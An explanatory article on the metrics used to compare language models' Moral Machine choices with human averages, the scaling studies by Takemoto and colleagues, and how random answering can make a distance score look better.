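# What the distance between language models' answers and human averages shows about moral preferences

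## How moral answers are turned into a distance from people

A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text how to continue text a user gives it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and engineers have begun to consider using them in cars and robots that would sometimes have to choose whom to protect or help first. Researchers therefore compare the models' moral answers with people's. They commonly give a model moral questions that many people have already answered, convert both sets of answers to numbers, and calculate how far apart the numbers are. The result is a distance score (smaller means closer), and the human numbers are the human reference.

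A small distance between a model's answers and the human average can indicate agreement, depending on how much of the original answers the numbers preserve. Tracing one human reference from the first click to the final figure helps show what is kept.

### The Moral Machine experiment

Perhaps the best-known human reference comes from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers from the MIT Media Lab and several universities opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes how the site shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have just failed and pictures of two possible outcomes, each of which kills somebody. In one dilemma, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the car's three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The site asks "What should the self-driving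 car do?" and visitors can answer only by clicking on one of the two outcomes.

Software built the dilemmas from twenty characters, including a pregnant woman, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat, with one to five characters on each side. Each session had thirteen dilemmas. Twelve tested six attributes of the characters, with two dilemmas for each: species (humans or pets), number, age, gender, physical fitness and social status. The other was entirely random. Every dilemma also varied three features of the situation: whether the car had to swerve or stay on course to spare a group, whether the group were passengers or pedestrians, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. These nine attributes allowed about 26 million possible dilemmas. The site collected 39.61 million decisions in ten languages, and Awad and colleagues put the number of participants at over 2.3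 million, in 233 countries and territories. Participants found the website and chose to play rather than being selected as a sample, and the researchers warn policymakers against treating the data as conclusive evidence of what societies want.

Nine attributes change at once, so a single decision doesn't show which one mattered. A visitor may spare the boy because he is young, crossing legally or part of the larger group. But the attributes are assigned at random, so over many dilemmas legality, group size and the rest balance out between the younger and older groups. Any remaining difference in how often people spare them must come from age.

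The measure of that difference is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. For age it is

$$\text{AMCE}_{\text{age}} = \Pr(\text{spared}\mid\text{younger}) - \Pr(\text{spared}\mid\text{older}),$$

averaged over all the combinations of the other attributes. Suppose people face 100 otherwise balanced dilemmas, and spare the younger group in 75 and the older group in 25. The AMCE is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If they had spared the older group in 75 cases it would be −0.5, and if they had split evenly it would be 0. The scale ends at 1 and −1, where the attribute settles every case. So the sign gives the preference direction (which side people favour), and the distance from zero gives the preference strength (how far their choices depart from coin-tossing). When each dilemma sets one younger group against one older group, the two probabilities add up to one, and an AMCE of $a$ means that people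 spare the favoured side in a share $(1+a)/2$ of cases.

Written out more fully, with $Y=1$ if the respondent spares a group and $Y=0$ if not, and $t$ for a combination of all the other attributes, the quantity is

$$\text{AMCE} = \sum_t \big(E[Y\mid \text{younger}, t] - E[Y\mid \text{older}, t]\big)\Pr(t).$$

A simple linear regression gives the estimate, with each dilemma entered as two records, one per group. Awad and colleagues explain in their supplement that this assumes earlier dilemmas do not influence later answers, the order of the two outcomes on the screen does not matter, and attributes are combined at random. The Moral Machine swapped left and right at random to guard against order effects. The assumption about order fails for an answerer with an order bias, meaning a tendency to pick an answer for its position or label rather than its content.

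The size of an AMCE also depends on which comparisons the designers chose. In the main data, a young group always faces an older one. The researchers also added a small number of dilemmas with similar groups on both sides, but left them out of the main results. They estimate that counting both kinds of dilemma equally would halve the effects of five character attributes and raise the effects of swerving, legality and being a passenger. A model's AMCEs are therefore comparable with the human ones only if the model was given the same mix of dilemmas.

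### The human values

All nine human effects run in a definite direction. The table lists them in the order of the published bar chart, longest bar first.

| Attribute | Favoured side | Human AMCE (Awad and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Species | humans over pets | strong |
| Number of characters | more over fewer | strong |
| Age | young over elderly | 0.49 |
| Law | lawful over unlawful pedestrians | moderate |
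| Social status | higher over lower | weaker but clear |
| Fitness | fit over large | weaker but clear |
| Gender | females over males | weaker but clear |
| Relation to the car | pedestrians over passengers | weak |
| Intervention | staying on course over swerving | 0.06 |

Awad and colleagues give the age and intervention effects as numbers and show the others as bars, so the table mixes numbers with their adjectives. The age effect of 0.49 means that people spared the younger side in roughly 75 cases out of 100, almost exactly as in the worked example. The intervention effect of 0.06 corresponds to a split of 53 to 47, which is hard to distinguish from indifference in any one person but is a real effect over tens of millions of choices. The axes of the paper's country scatter plots give a rough idea of three more effects, running from 0.4 to 0.6 for sparing more characters, from 0.2 to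 0.5 for sparing those of higher status and from 0 to 0.3 for sparing females. Readers can compute all nine effects to several decimals from the released data, or take them from the human row of the table in Takemoto's public code repository for *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026).

These global figures pool decisions, so countries with more visitors count for more, which matters because preferences vary by country. Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by their nine effects into three clusters, which they labelled Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young is much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one, which also has a much weaker preference for humans over pets. The effects varied in strength with respondents' gender, age, income, education, politics and religion, but none reversed direction. For example,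 men and women both favoured sparing females, but women did so more strongly.

The Moral Machine's results portal rescales each AMCE across 117 countries, so that the country with the weakest preference gets 0 and the country with the strongest gets 1 (Ng and Kasneci, 2026, *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*). On sparing more characters, the United States scores 0.68 and Japan 0.00. People in Japan still favour the larger group on balance, but less strongly than people in any other country listed. Because a portal score of 0 doesn't mean an AMCE of zero, subtracting a portal score from an AMCE, or the reverse, gives a meaningless result.

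### Ratings and shares

Many moral surveys use statements instead of dilemmas. Respondents rate how far they agree with each statement on a numbered scale (say from 1, "strongly disagree", to 5, "strongly agree"), and the survey reports the mean rating. Other surveys report the share of people who chose each option. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) uses such shares from the World Values Survey, a long-running international questionnaire with more than 1,000 respondents per country. Each share is the number of people in a country who chose an option, divided by the number who chose any option. The full set of shares for a question is its answer distribution.

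The share of people who pick each answer determines the mean, but different sets of shares can give the same mean. On a five-point scale, the mean is 3 both when everyone picks 3 and when half the people pick 1 and the other half pick 5, although the first population is unanimous and the second is split between opposite extremes.

Researchers also need a distribution of the model's answers, and there are several ways to get one. They can ask the same question many times and count the answers, read the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, or ask the model to estimate a percentage for each option. Liu and colleagues ask for percentages because earlier work that compared three methods found this one the most accurate. The methods can give different results, so "the model's distribution" always depends on the method used.

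### From two sets of numbers to one distance

Suppose that, when asked whether to spare a younger group or an older one, people choose the younger group 75% of the time and a model chooses it 90% of the time. The distribution of answers is then $q=(0.75,\,0.25)$ for the people and $p=(0.90,\,0.10)$ for the model. The corresponding AMCEs are 0.5 and 0.8.

Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance, extended to as many dimensions as there are numbers to compare. If the model's effects are $m_1,\dots,m_n$ and the human effects are $h_1,\dots,h_n$, it is

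$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{n}(m_j-h_j)^2}.$$

The distance for age alone is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If the model also misses the human effect on another attribute by 0.4, the distance becomes $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.4^2}=0.5$. Squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones with the same total. The root mean squared error (RMSE) averages the squared differences instead of summing them, so it equals $D/\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.35 in the two-attribute example. For the nine Moral Machine attributes, the RMSE is exactly a third of the Euclidean distance, so two papers can report different numbers for seemingly the same comparison if they use different measures.

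Moral Machine scores for language models are usually computed the way Takemoto (2023) did it in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*. He wrote the dilemmas out in words, asked each model to choose "Case 1" or "Case 2", dropped the replies that chose neither, and computed nine AMCEs from the rest with the original experiment's code. The distance score is the Euclidean distance between those nine numbers and the nine human ones. His 2026 paper uses the same score but reverses some signs. For example, a positive gender effect means sparing females in the 2023 paper and sparing males in the 2026 paper. The distance is the same under either sign convention, as long as the model and human effects both use it.

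Researchers most often use Euclidean distance and RMSE to compare averages, either AMCEs or mean ratings, but both measures also work on shares. For the two shares above, the RMSE is 0.15. The measures below compare whole answer distributions.

Total variation adds up the gaps between the shares and halves the sum:

$$\text{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_k |p_k-q_k|.$$

In the example, the distance is ½(0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15. This is the smallest share of the model's answers that would have to change for its distribution to match the human one, here 15 in every 100. The distance ranges from 0 to 1.

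Kullback-Leibler divergence comes from information theory, and one can read it as the cost of using the model's distribution to forecast the human answers:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q\parallel p)=\sum_k q_k\log_2\frac{q_k}{p_k}.$$

With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, and the example gives 0.133 bits. The divergence is not symmetrical. Using the human distribution to predict the model's answers, instead of the reverse, gives 0.105 bits, so a reported value cannot be interpreted unless the paper states the order. If the model never chooses an option that even one person in a thousand chose, the divergence from the human distribution to the model's is infinite.

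Jensen-Shannon divergence removes both difficulties by comparing each distribution with the midpoint between them:

$$\text{JSD}(p,q)=\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(p\parallel m)+\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(q\parallel m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q).$$

Here the midpoint is (0.825, 0.175) and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.029 bits, out of a maximum of 1. Some researchers report its square root, the similarly named Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0.17 for the same pair.

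None of the measures on shares described so far depends on the order of the options. On an agreement scale that is a loss, since "agree" is nearer to "strongly agree" than "strongly disagree" is. Wasserstein distance puts the order back in. Picture each distribution as piles of earth along the scale: the distance is the least work needed to reshape one set of piles into the other, where work is the amount moved times the number of steps it travels. With $P_k$ and $Q_k$ for the shares added up from the first option to the $k$th, and options one step apart,

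$$W(p,q)=\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}|P_k-Q_k|.$$

With two options, the answers are only one step apart, so the Wasserstein distance (0.15) equals total variation. The two measures can differ on longer scales. Suppose that everyone in a population answers 4 on a five-point scale, while one model always answers 5 and another always answers 1. Total variation is 1, its maximum, for both models, but the Wasserstein distance is 1 for the model that answers 5 and 3 for the model that answers 1.

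Liu and colleagues turn this distance into an alignment score by dividing it by its largest possible value, $K-1$, subtracting the result from 1 and averaging over the questions. A perfect match scores 1, and the two models would score 0.75 and 0.25. Such a score measures distributional alignment, the degree to which a model's answer distribution matches a population's, so it rises as the distance falls.

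Comparing averages can give a different result from comparing distributions. For the unanimous population at 3 and the population split between 1 and 5, the distance between the means is 0, while total variation is 1 and Wasserstein distance is 2. For a single question with two options, the average determines the distribution, because the two shares add up to 1. AMCEs average over both people and dilemmas, so different patterns of answers can produce the same AMCE. An effect of 0.5 could come from a public in which three quarters always spare the young and one quarter always spare the old, or from one in which every person spares the young three times out of four.

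### Entropy and the uniform distribution

Two answer distributions can differ in where the answers fall and also in how widely they spread. Standard deviation measures the spread of ratings. For options in general the usual measure is entropy,

$$H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k,$$

with the term for an empty option counted as zero. Entropy is 0 when all the answers fall on one option. It is highest under the uniform distribution, in which each of $K$ options has probability $1/K$, and its value there is $\log_2 K$: 1 bit for two options and about 2.32 bits for five. The people in the example, at 75 to 25, have an entropy of 0.81 bits, and the model, at 90 to 10, has 0.47. The model leans the same way as the people and spreads its answers less.

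Entropy measures how evenly answers are spread across the options, regardless of which option gets which share, so it doesn't measure a model's distance from people. A model that spares the old nine times out of ten has the same entropy, 0.47 bits, as one that spares the young nine times out of ten. *Dropouts in Confidence* (2025), a study of language models on Moral Machine dilemmas, uses entropy to measure a model's uncertainty. For a population, the same formula measures how much people disagree with each other, and a public split 75 to 25 may include nobody who feels uncertain.

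An answerer that chooses each of the two options with equal probability in every dilemma has an AMCE of 0 on all nine attributes. Its distance from the human reference can still be calculated, as it can for any set of nine numbers.

### Three things "moral preference" can mean

Much of the disagreement about distance scores comes down to the word "preference", which researchers use in at least three senses.

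In the minimal sense, a person or model has a moral preference if changing one attribute, with everything else held fixed, shifts their choices on average, regardless of how the shift comes about. An average marginal component effect (AMCE) measures this shift in the same way for people and models.

In a more demanding sense, a moral preference is a stable disposition. The effect must reappear when someone rewords the question, renames the answers or changes their order, and perhaps also when the story concerns something other than a car. Even the human figures may not meet this standard. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray's reply to the Moral Machine paper, reports several studies with a revised format, in which people overwhelmingly wanted self-driving cars to treat human lives equally, whatever the person's gender, age or status. Bigman and Gray conclude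 that the forced choice between two groups produced the apparent preference for unequal treatment. If they are right, the 0.49 for age is still a correct record of what visitors clicked, but a model with a similar figure is similar to people only in how they answer one kind of question.

In the most demanding sense, a moral preference is a choice made for a moral reason. For example, someone spares a child because the child has most of their life ahead, and would choose differently without that reason. People can make the same choice for different reasons, or for no real reason. Awad and colleagues point out that visitors could weigh all nine attributes against each other or follow a simple rule, such as always letting the car continue ahead. The site invited visitors to say how important they thought each attribute had been in their decisions, but the published analysis leaves those answers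 out. The human reference therefore records what people chose but not why, so a distance from it can only compare choices.

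## The case for reading a small distance as shared moral preferences

Researchers who rely on distance scores can argue that choices are the right thing to compare, whatever the reasons behind them. Takemoto makes much of this argument in his 2026 paper, the last of three studies that apply the Moral Machine to language models.

### Preferences instead of right answers

To test a model's ethics, researchers often collect judgments from a crowd, treat one answer to each question as correct, and count how often the model gives it. Takemoto accepts that such tests show whether a model knows established norms. But reasonable people disagree about whether an unavoidable crash should kill two elderly pedestrians or one young passenger, and accuracy can't be measured without an agreed correct answer.

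Using the majority's choice as the answer key doesn't solve the problem, because it ignores how divided people were. People spared the young about 75% of the time. If sparing the young counts as correct, a model that always does so scores 100%, while a model that does so as often as people do scores only 75%. A distance score reverses this ranking because it also reflects the quarter of human choices that went against the young. The second model has an AMCE of 0.5 for age and a distance of about 0 from people, while the first has an AMCE of 1 and a distance of about 0.5.

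Randomised attributes also let researchers find out what sways a model without relying on its explanations, which can be false. Explanations from PaLM 2, a Google model, often gave fewer deaths as the reason for a choice when both groups were the same size. The files released with the first study, *Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models* (2023), show that in dilemmas about numbers, the larger group contains the same characters as the smaller one, plus at least one more. Only the extra characters can therefore explain a consistent preference for the larger group.

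Generating dilemmas at random also makes memorisation less of a worry. Takemoto points out that the attributes combine in so many ways that his exact dilemmas are unlikely to appear in a model's training text. That seems right, but the training text could still describe the Moral Machine's published results, which might help a model match the averages even if it hasn't memorised any particular dilemma.

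Finally, a single distance lets researchers rank dozens of models. A very small distance is also hard to get, because the Euclidean distance over nine attributes is never smaller than the largest single gap. A model at a distance of 0.3 would be within 0.3 of the human effect on every attribute. In the minimal sense of "moral preference", such a model would share people's moral preferences almost by definition.

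### From four models to fifty-two

In the 2023 study, Takemoto tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, PaLM 2, and a seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. He generated 50,000 dilemmas and gave them all to every model except GPT-4, which got only 10,000 because of the cost. The instructions asked which case was better for autonomous driving, which is close to the question on the Moral Machine website. He left out a larger version of Llama 2 because it almost never picked a case.

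GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were closest to people, and PaLM 2 was furthest away. The individual effects help explain this ranking. GPT-4's three strongest preferences were for humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones and lawful pedestrians over unlawful ones, all of which people share. Llama 2 was nearly indifferent between humans and pets and favoured passengers over pedestrians. PaLM 2 leaned towards smaller groups, with an AMCE of about −0.3. Among 130 countries, Japan had the weakest preference for larger groups, with an AMCE that Ng and Kasneci give as 0.374. So the choices of the model with the largest distance went against the average in every country on a basic moral preference.

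Four models are too few to show a pattern, so bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025) extended the comparison to 52 in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*. They kept the prompts and default settings but cut the number of dilemmas to 10,000 for many of the newer models and 5,000 for OpenAI's o1. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones have since overtaken them, so the results are now mainly useful as evidence about the method.

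The distances ranged from 0.6, for the January 2024 version of GPT-4, to 2.0, for the versions of Google's Gemma 2 with two and nine billion parameters. The median distance was 0.9 for proprietary models and 1.2 for open models, which anyone can download. Most of that difference seems to come from size. Open models with more than 10 billion parameters also had a median of 0.9, and larger open models tended to be closer to people. The rank correlation between size and distance among open models was −0.54, where −1 would mean that the larger of any two models was always closer. Llama models with 70 billion parameters had distances of 0.7 to 0.8, compared with 1.2 to 1.5 for those with one to three billion.

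There were plenty of exceptions. The one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 was closer to people (a distance of 1.2) than the three-billion-parameter version (1.5). Updates didn't reliably bring models closer either. The distance was 0.8 for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 but 1.6 for Llama 3.1 of the same size. Over three releases, the two-billion-parameter Gemma went from 1.1 to 1.2 and then to 2.0. Someone who trusts the score can reply that developers weren't training these models to match the Moral Machine, so there was no reason for every update to reduce the distance.

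Similar distances don't imply similar preferences, even between versions of the same model. GPT-3.5's distance stayed between 0.7 and 0.9 across versions, but its AMCE for sparing lawful pedestrians fell from 0.7 in the March 2023 version to about 0 in later ones. The human value is roughly 0.4, so the model went from 0.3 above it to 0.4 below it, with little effect on the total distance.

A distance of 0.9 is much larger than the 0.3 in the argument above. Judging whether it still counts as small requires a random baseline, which is the distance from the human averages to the answers of an imaginary respondent who chooses by coin toss.

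### Distance and model size

Takemoto's January 2026 study tests the size pattern on 75 model configurations, from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. The configurations differ in model size, version, and whether the model uses extended reasoning, which means working through intermediate steps before answering. Standard configurations answered 10,000 dilemmas, and those with extended reasoning answered the first 5,000 because they take longer.

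The distance $D$ fell with the number of parameters $S$ roughly as a power law:

$$D \propto S^{-0.10}.$$

Increasing the parameters tenfold reduces the distance by about 21% ($10^{-0.10}\approx 0.79$), so halving it takes about a thousand times the parameters. In Takemoto's simplest regression, the predicted distance is about 1.4 for a model with one billion parameters and about 0.7 for one with a thousand billion.

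The rank correlation between size and distance was −0.73, stronger than in the earlier study. A power law had an $R^2$ of 0.50, so size accounts for half the variation in the logarithm of the distance. It fitted much better than a straight line (0.16) or an exponential curve (0.19), but hardly better than a logarithmic curve (0.47). We can't conclude much from the last comparison, because the gap is small and the power law's $R^2$ is for the logarithm of the distance, while the logarithmic curve's is for the distance itself. The data show that larger models' answers tend to be closer to people's, but they are weaker evidence for the "fundamental scaling law" that Takemoto suggests.

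Even so, this is probably the best evidence that distance scores measure something real. If the scores were pure noise, they would not fall steadily as model size increases by three orders of magnitude. They also fell with size within each of the four main model families, DeepSeek, Gemma, Llama and Qwen, so no single developer's methods can explain the trend.

Size could still be a proxy for something else, such as better training methods in newer models. Takemoto checked this with a mixed-effects model, a regression that gives each family its own baseline and slope. Adding the release date didn't improve the fit (p = 0.76). But he acknowledges that 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so a trend over time would be hard to detect. In the fullest regression, the exponent for size was −0.12.

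Extended reasoning went with smaller distances, mainly in small models. With $S$ in billions of parameters, the regression estimates that switching from standard to extended reasoning changes $\log_{10} D$ by

$$-0.156+0.057\log_{10} S.$$

The formula gives a distance about 30% smaller at one billion parameters, 20% smaller at 10 billion and 9% smaller at 100 billion. The first coefficient can't be read directly as a 16% reduction because the scale is logarithmic. The estimated benefit of reasoning disappears at around 550 billion parameters, but the coefficients are too uncertain to treat that figure as exact. Takemoto attributes the decline to very large models already getting much of the benefit of reasoning from their size.

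This evidence has several limitations. The parameter counts for GPT and Claude models are estimates from a paper about detecting medical errors, because the companies don't publish the real ones. Versions of one model, or the same model with reasoning on and off, are not independent observations, so the 75 configurations provide less evidence than 75 unrelated models would. Takemoto reports that large models cluster more tightly around the trend and therefore calls them more reliable, but he judged the clustering by looking at the graph.

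The number of parameters is an imperfect measure of scale. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a preprint on how alignment measures change as models grow, calls it ambiguous because developers who make the best use of their computing power add training text as they add parameters. A fall in distance could come from more parameters, more text or both. Takemoto acknowledges that only controlled experiments could separate the effect of size from the effects of everything that grows with it, but says such experiments are impractical for models this large.

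The trend also does not show that moral reasoning improves. Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *MoReBench*, assess the reasoning process as well as the outcome, and find that scaling laws fail to predict how well models do. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) sorts models' explanations of their moral choices into stages of moral development and finds little variation with model size. Both results are compatible with Takemoto's, because his measure uses only the final choice between two cases, and a larger model can choose more as people do without explaining its choices any better. A match in choices does not establish a stable disposition either. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, revisit the 2023 experiment and describe models' moral decisions as brittle and inconsistent.

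### The same directions, held more strongly

Takemoto noticed in 2023 that models often favour the same side as people, but much more strongly, and he called their decisions "uncompromising". In a larger study, he and bin Ahmad found the same pattern in many of the 52 models they tested. The table gives that study's approximate AMCEs for people and three groups of models. A positive number favours the first side named, and a dash marks an effect whose size the paper shows only in a chart.

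| Attribute | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | over 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| More over fewer | 0.6 to 0.7 | over 0.9 | 0.7 | – |
| Lawful over unlawful | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | – |
| Young over elderly | 0.5 | – | 0.2 | – |
| Higher over lower status | 0.3 | – | – | −0.3 |
| Fit over large | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Females over males | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
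| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | over 0.5 | −0.4 |

GPT-4 prefers the same side as people on five of the six attributes with a figure, and its preference is stronger on all five. For example, when choosing between humans and pets, people spare the humans in about 80 cases out of 100, and GPT-4 does so in more than 95. The exception is fitness, where GPT-4 slightly favours large people over fit ones.

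With these rounded figures, GPT-4's squared gaps from people on the six attributes add up to about 0.6. This gives a distance of just under 0.8, at the top of the range that bin Ahmad and Takemoto report for the GPT-4 family. More than four fifths of the sum comes from the five attributes on which GPT-4 favours the same side as people, so most of the distance comes from its preferences being stronger than people's.

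Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus, by contrast, have a distance of 1.2, and about 70% of the squared gaps in the table come from status, fitness and the choice between pedestrians and passengers, where they favour the opposite side from people. This supports the case for distance scores up to a point, because the models that reverse several human preferences are further away than the model that mostly exaggerates them. A small distance is also a demanding standard, since a model can agree with people about every priority and still be far from them because it is too decisive. *Dropouts in Confidence* offers some support for this reading, as it found that adding randomness to the models as they answered made them less confident and improved their alignment with people.

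It is less clear why models exaggerate, and the studies don't test the explanations they offer. Takemoto suggests that training often rewards confident predictions, and that training text comes largely from Western sources. He notes that earlier research linked the preference for saving more people to individualism, so a model trained on Western text might learn an exaggerated version of that preference. He and bin Ahmad also suggest that models may pick up old principles such as "women and children first" and apply them too rigidly.

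### Distance and judgment in practice

The three papers draw practical conclusions from these results. The first suggests that models close to human preferences may be suitable for use in self-driving cars. The second cautions that the larger models, which are generally the closest to people, are too slow for decisions that a car must make in milliseconds. The third proposes that designers could predict from a model's size how well it will match people, and weigh that against the cost of running it.

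All of this assumes that closer is better, but the papers give reasons to doubt that. The human reference comes mostly from participants in Western countries, and Takemoto says that closeness to it is not closeness to any universal moral standard. People's average choices also conflict with some official rules. Germany's ethics code for automated driving calls for equal treatment regardless of personal characteristics, whereas the Moral Machine's visitors favoured the young, the fit and those of higher status. A model that treated everyone equally would follow the code better than one that copied the visitors, but it would be further from the human average on those attributes.

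Takemoto also acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that a smaller distance means better moral judgment in practice. He recommends having people evaluate the models' decisions alongside the distance scores. Until someone does that, we can't tell whether the drop in predicted distance, from 1.4 for his small models to 0.7 for his large ones, would improve what a car or a robot does, or by how much.

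## The case that a small distance can come from answers with no preference

Someone who settles every dilemma by tossing a coin has no moral preferences, but their answers can still be closer to the human average than those of a model that agrees with people about every priority. An example with invented numbers shows how this happens, and the same arithmetic gives a baseline for judging the published scores.

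### Three imaginary answerers

If people's AMCEs are 0.6 for species, 0.5 for age and 0.1 for gender, they spare humans over pets in 80 cases out of 100, the young over the old in 75, and females over males in 55. These AMCEs are close to the real human effects.

| Answerer | Species | Age | Gender | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.79 |
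| Weakly reversed | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Strong | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.88 |

The random answerer tosses a coin every time. The weakly reversed answerer is almost as indifferent, but leans very slightly towards pets and the old. The strong answerer always spares humans and the young, and spares females in 85 cases out of 100. Only the strong answerer has the same priorities as people, and it has the largest distance of the three:

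$$\sqrt{0.4^2+0.5^2+0.6^2}=0.88.$$

Gender accounts for almost half of the sum under the root. People barely favour females, so any firm preference for females overshoots the human average. If the human effect on an attribute is $h$, a model that favours the same side with an effect above $2h$ is further from people on that attribute than a coin flip is. For gender the limit is 0.2, or a split of 60 to 40. For species it is 1.2, which is above the maximum possible effect of 1, so even a model that always spares humans is closer to people than a coin flip is.

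A defender of distance scores can say that it is correct to score the coin-tosser as closer to people. People spare females 55% of the time, the coin-tosser 50% and the strong answerer 85%. If what matters is how often each group survives, the coin-tosser treats men and women more as people do than the strong answerer does.

But that is a different question from whether a model shares people's priorities, and another simple measure ranks the three answerers differently. If everyone's splits are the same in every dilemma, an answerer with effect $a$ makes the same choice as a randomly picked person with probability

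$$\frac{(1+a)(1+h)}{4}+\frac{(1-a)(1-h)}{4}=\frac{1+ah}{2}.$$

Averaged over the three attributes, the strong answerer agrees with a random person 70% of the time, the random answerer 50% and the weakly reversed one 49%. Two random people agree only 60% of the time. So people would agree most often with the strong answerer, even though it has the largest distance from the human averages.

### How coin-tossing can reduce a distance

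Suppose the strong answerer starts tossing a coin in 53% of dilemmas and answers the other 47% as before. Its AMCEs shrink to 0.47, 0.47 and 0.33, and its distance from people falls from 0.88 to about 0.27, although its moral view has not changed.

The general rule takes a few lines of algebra. Write $a$ for the list of the model's effects and $h$ for the list of human effects. If the model keeps its own answer with probability $c$ and otherwise tosses a coin, its new effects are $ca$, because the coin contributes nothing. The squared distance is then

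$$|ca-h|^2=c^2|a|^2-2c\,(a\cdot h)+|h|^2.$$

Here $a\cdot h$ is the dot product: multiply the model's effect by the human effect on each attribute, and add up the results. $|a|^2$ is the sum of the model's squared effects. Setting the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives the value that makes the distance smallest:

$$c^*=\frac{a\cdot h}{|a|^2}.$$

For the strong answerer, $c^*$ is 1.17/2.49, or 0.47. When $c^*$ is 1 or more, random answers only increase the distance. When it is between 0 and 1, some coin-tossing reduces the distance. When it is zero or negative, as it is for the weakly reversed answerer, tossing a coin every time gives the smallest distance. A model is further from people than a coin-tosser would be exactly when $c^*$ is below one half.

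Coin-tossing would also bring a real model closer to the human averages. For GPT-4's six effects in the comparison of 52 models, $c^*$ is about 0.57, if we read "over 0.9" as 0.95 and use the midpoint where the human figure is a range. If GPT-4 had tossed a coin in 43% of the dilemmas, its distance on those six attributes would have fallen from about 0.8 to under 0.4, but it's hard to see why anyone would prefer that version of GPT-4 in a car.

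*Dropouts in Confidence* reports a similar case, in which added randomness improved the models' measured alignment with people. The randomness came from dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of a network. Most of the resulting rise in entropy was in mutual information, which reflects how much the answers differ between the thinned-out versions of a model. The uncertainty within each version (the conditional entropy) hardly changed. But averaging over versions with different answers pulls the overall split towards 50 to 50, and the shrinkage rule predicts that this alone will bring an overconfident model's effects closer to the human ones. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that the models' moral priorities became more human.

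A model's distance from people may also depend on its temperature, a setting developers can adjust to control how often the model departs from its most likely next word. In 2023, Takemoto left the temperature at its default for every model. A higher temperature could have brought the most decisive models closer to people without changing what they had learned.

### The random baseline for the Moral Machine

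A coin-tosser's effects are all zero, so its distance from people is just the length of the human vector:

$$D_{\text{random}}=\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{9}h_j^2}.$$

With 0.49 for age and 0.06 for staying on course, the squares of the rounded human effects given earlier add up to between 1.20 and 1.40. The random baseline is the square root of that sum, about 1.1 to 1.2. The same calculation with the nine numbers in the human row of Takemoto's public table would give the exact figure.

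The calculation works only with AMCEs. On the results portal's rescaled country scores, a respondent who chose at random would score below zero on the three attributes that Ng and Kasneci study, because every ranked country favours the same side of each attribute on balance.

Some of the published distances look less impressive against this baseline. The median proprietary model among the 52 had a distance of 0.9, about a fifth to a quarter smaller than coin tosses would give. The median open model had a distance of 1.2, so roughly half of the open models were no closer to people than coin tosses would be.

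Another imaginary answerer always spares humans over pets, always spares the larger group, and tosses a coin when neither rule applies. It takes no account of age, law or status, yet its distance from the human averages, calculated with the same rounded values, is also about 0.9. A typical proprietary model from 2023 or 2024 was about as close.

One can infer very little about how a model behaves from a distance near the baseline. Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus had a distance of 1.2, the same as answering by coin toss, but both had clear preferences. Their effect of 0.7 for gender means that they spared females in about 85 cases out of 100, and their −0.5 for fitness means that they spared large people over fit people in about 75.

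Takemoto's 2026 scaling study looks different against the baseline too. The simplest of its mixed-effects regressions has the fitted curve

$$\log_{10}D=0.142-0.096\log_{10}S.$$

$S$ must be in billions of parameters, because if it counted single parameters, the curve would put a one-billion-parameter model at a distance of 0.19, far below anything in the earlier comparison. The curve reaches 1.2 at about 4.5 billion parameters and 1.1 at about 11 billion, so the typical model below that size gives answers further from the human average than coin tosses would. The crossing point is approximate because the curve is so flat, and a baseline of 1.0 would move it to about 30 billion.

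Distance still falls as models grow, and the baseline is the same for all of them, but the left-hand side of the graph has more than one possible interpretation. A fall in average distance from 1.4 to 1.2 could mean that models were learning human priorities, but it would also happen if small models had strong, arbitrary preferences and slightly larger ones were merely more indifferent.

For the largest models the evidence is better. A model can only be closer to people than the coin-tosser if

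$$2\,(a\cdot h)>|a|^2,$$

so its preferences must lean the human way overall, even if a few of them are reversed. They can't be very weak either. A model at a distance of 0.6, the best result among the 52, must have a vector of effects with a length of at least 0.5, because otherwise it would be too close to the coin-tosser to be that close to people. No amount of indifference can produce a distance of 0.6. But the drop from 1.1 to the 0.7 that the curve predicts for the very largest models could still come partly from softer preferences and not from better-matched ones, as the GPT-4 calculation shows.

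The smaller Gemma 2 models, at a distance of 2.0, were much too far from the human averages to be answering at random. They must have had strong preferences, many of which people don't share.

### Reporting preference strength beside the distance

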